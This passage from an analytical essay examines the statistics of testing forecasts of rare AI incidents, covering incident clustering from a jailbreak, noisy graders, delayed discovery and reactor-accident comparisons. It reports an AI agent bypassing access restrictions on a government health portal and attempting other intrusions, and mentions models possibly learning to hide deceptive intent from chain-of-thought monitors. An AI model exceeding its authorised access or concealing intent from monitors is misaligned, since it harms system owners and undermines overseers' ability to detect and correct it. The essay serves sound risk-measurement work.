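The Poisson calculations assume that incidents are independent, but one software bug or one popular jailbreak can cause hundreds. The effective sample size formula from importance sampling gives an effective count that accounts for this, using the number of incidents from each cause as the weights. Suppose a developer finds 200 incidents, of which 99 have separate causes and 101 come from one jailbreak. The effective count is about 3.9, so the relative error of the measured rate is about 50%, instead of 7% for 200 independent incidents.

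Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If each cause produces ten incidents, the forecast of $10^{-7}$ over ten million conversations implies an expected 0.1 causes. The chance of a clean record is then 90% if the forecast is correct, 74% if the true probability is three times higher, and 37% if it is ten times higher. Without clustering, the last figure would be 0.005%.

Forecasting errors can share a cause too. The sign-flip test that Williams and colleagues used assumes that the categories are independent. But a fault in the simulated tools could lower several forecasts together, and the 20 categories would provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. For both kinds of dependence, the developer should publish the number of distinct causes beside the number of incidents, using a rule fixed in advance to decide when two incidents share a cause.

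### When most flags are false alarms

With $p = 10^{-6}$, a false-positive rate of $f = 10^{-4}$ and no missed incidents, ten million conversations yield about 10 real incidents and 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of the flags are false. Solving the earlier formula for the rate $q$ that a grader reports gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f},$$

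where $s$ is the grader's sensitivity, the fraction of real incidents that it flags.

Even if the team knows $f$ exactly, this correction is very noisy when $p$ is much smaller than $f$. The number of flags varies by about 32 between samples of ten million, three times the number of real incidents. Estimating $p$ to within 50% would take about 400 million graded conversations, compared with 4 million for a perfect grader.

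In practice the team has to estimate $f$, and small errors in it are disastrous. Suppose the team believes that $f$ is $0.9 \times 10^{-4}$ when it is really $10^{-4}$. The corrected estimate is then $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 11 times too high. If the team believes $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, the estimate is negative. For a sensitive grader, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N} + \frac{f}{M}},$$

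where $M$ is the number of harmless conversations that the team used to measure $f$. With $M = 100{,}000$, the second term alone gives an error of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or 32 times the true probability, however much traffic the team grades. Reducing that error to half of $p$ would take 400 million conversations that the team knows to be harmless. To know that, it would need the accurate grader that it lacks.

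Reading the flagged conversations, about 1,010 here, works better than subtracting an estimated error rate. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, about ten will remain alongside the ten real incidents, and a second careful review can remove most of these false alarms.

The team still has to allow for incidents that the grader missed. If $s$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, then $p$ is uncertain by a factor of 1.8, which is tolerable when forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten. The greater danger is that $s$ is far lower than anyone thinks. Teams usually measure sensitivity on incidents that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to detect. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its chain of thought, and that future models may learn to hide it. In this example, if sensitivity fell from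 1 to 0, the number of flags would fall from about 1,010 to 1,000, which is too small a change to notice.

### Incidents discovered late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the intrusion to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August and its notice to the Australian government to 10 September. A count of known incidents at the end of July would therefore have omitted this one. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia is investigating why its systems failed to detect the breach.

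Other cases took even longer to become public. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reports that OpenAI agents tried in late May to break into a University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, identified more undisclosed incidents from before July. In September, OpenAI still expected its review to take a few more months, so the count for May wasn't yet final.

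A simple model shows how much delay can matter. Suppose incidents occur at a steady rate and the time to discovery has an exponential distribution with mean $D$. After $T$ days, the fraction discovered so far is

$$1 - \frac{D}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/D}\right).$$

The Medicare breach took 54 days to discover. If that were the average delay, the developer would have discovered 23% of the incidents that had occurred by day 30, 51% by day 90 and 85% after a year. If a forecast of three incidents in the first 90 days were correct, there would be a 21% chance that the developer knew of none by day 90, compared with 5% if incidents were discovered immediately. One case can't establish the average delay, and delays measured soon after release will look too short because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet.

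Grading a random sample of all traffic avoids this wait, but only for behaviour that the grader recognises. A sample of only customers' conversations would have missed the Medicare breach, which happened during an internal capability evaluation. A developer should state which uses its forecast covers, and update the incident count long after the measurement period ends.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

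A developer that forecasts a serious problem will usually try to prevent it. Suppose it correctly forecasts a rate of $10^{-5}$ for a model, then adds a filter that stops 90% of the incidents. The measured rate will be $10^{-6}$, so the forecast will look ten times too high. The developer can still test the original forecast by counting blocked attempts together with those that got through. It can also rerun the simulation with the filter and publish a separate forecast for the released version.

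Sometimes the developer withholds the model. Williams and colleagues measure the outcome only if the model is released, and say that the forecasts can inform that decision. This biases the record, because developers are more likely to release a model whose forecast happens to be too low.

The bias can be large even if the forecasting method is unbiased. Suppose true rates vary between models around $10^{-6}$ with a standard deviation of 0.5 in $\log_{10}$ units, and forecast errors have the same spread. If the developer releases only models with forecasts below $10^{-6}$, the forecasts will be too low by a factor of 1.9 on average (geometric mean) for released models and too high by the same factor for withheld ones. The developer cannot check the withheld models' forecasts against counts from real use, because those models are never deployed. It could test some of these forecasts by running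 the models offline on later conversations, although that measures simulated behaviour.

Changes after release also make a small forecast harder to check. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from 7 to 21 days after its release. This short period leaves less time for safeguards and system prompts to change, but it also limits the number of rare incidents. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty repair can make a system less reliable by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. If a developer patches its model every ten million conversations, no single version can run long enough without an incident to put the 95% upper limit on its rate below $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Combining the records of several versions lowers this limit only if the patches did no harm.

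### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have argued about most of these problems using real accidents. They estimate the frequency of core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel) by modelling the sequences of equipment failures and other events that could cause it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US nuclear regulator, gives estimates of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ per reactor-year for American boiling-water reactors. Estimates from worldwide accident counts run from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-3}$.

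The strength of the contradiction depends on how one counts accidents. At the highest of those American estimates, 14,500 reactor-years should produce 1.16 accidents. The table compares that figure with four of the counts that Siu and colleagues list, using 14,500 reactor-years for each.

| Accidents included | Count | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 11% |
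| Chernobyl, three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 3% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fermi 1, three Fukushima reactors | 6 | 0.13% |
| The same six and five others | 11 | 1 in 22 million |

The three Fukushima reactors failed after the same earthquake and tsunami, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. The highest worldwide estimate, $2 \times 10^{-3}$, comes from counting them as three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years for reactors of similar design. Counting them as one accident reduces the estimate to about $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

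Other lists use different definitions. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events in over 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, treating Fukushima as one event. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks events by cost and includes more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely only on the official international severity scale. But it covers the whole nuclear fuel cycle, so its total can't be compared directly with a forecast of core damage.

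Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike and unchanging. Estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have modified plants in response to accidents and to the risk assessments themselves. The objection is reasonable, but if engineers could exclude every accident because the plant had a different design or they had since fixed the fault, no accident could refute the estimate for current plants. Forecasters can avoid this by specifying, before any accident, which plants and period their estimate covers.

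Near misses provide more data than accidents do. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, included them when estimating the frequency of core melt, then used Bayes' theorem to combine the result with an earlier risk study's estimate. A near miss with a 10% chance of becoming an accident might count as a tenth of an accident. The failed attempts on Data USA and the New Mexico library could count similarly towards a forecast of successful intrusions. However, the 10% has to come from a model of how the event could have escalated, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the kind of modelling it is meant to test.

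The risk assessments did better on events common enough to count. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates they assumed for individual components generally agreed with operating records. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data. But core damage usually requires several such failures together, and separate records of each component or system can't show how often that will happen.
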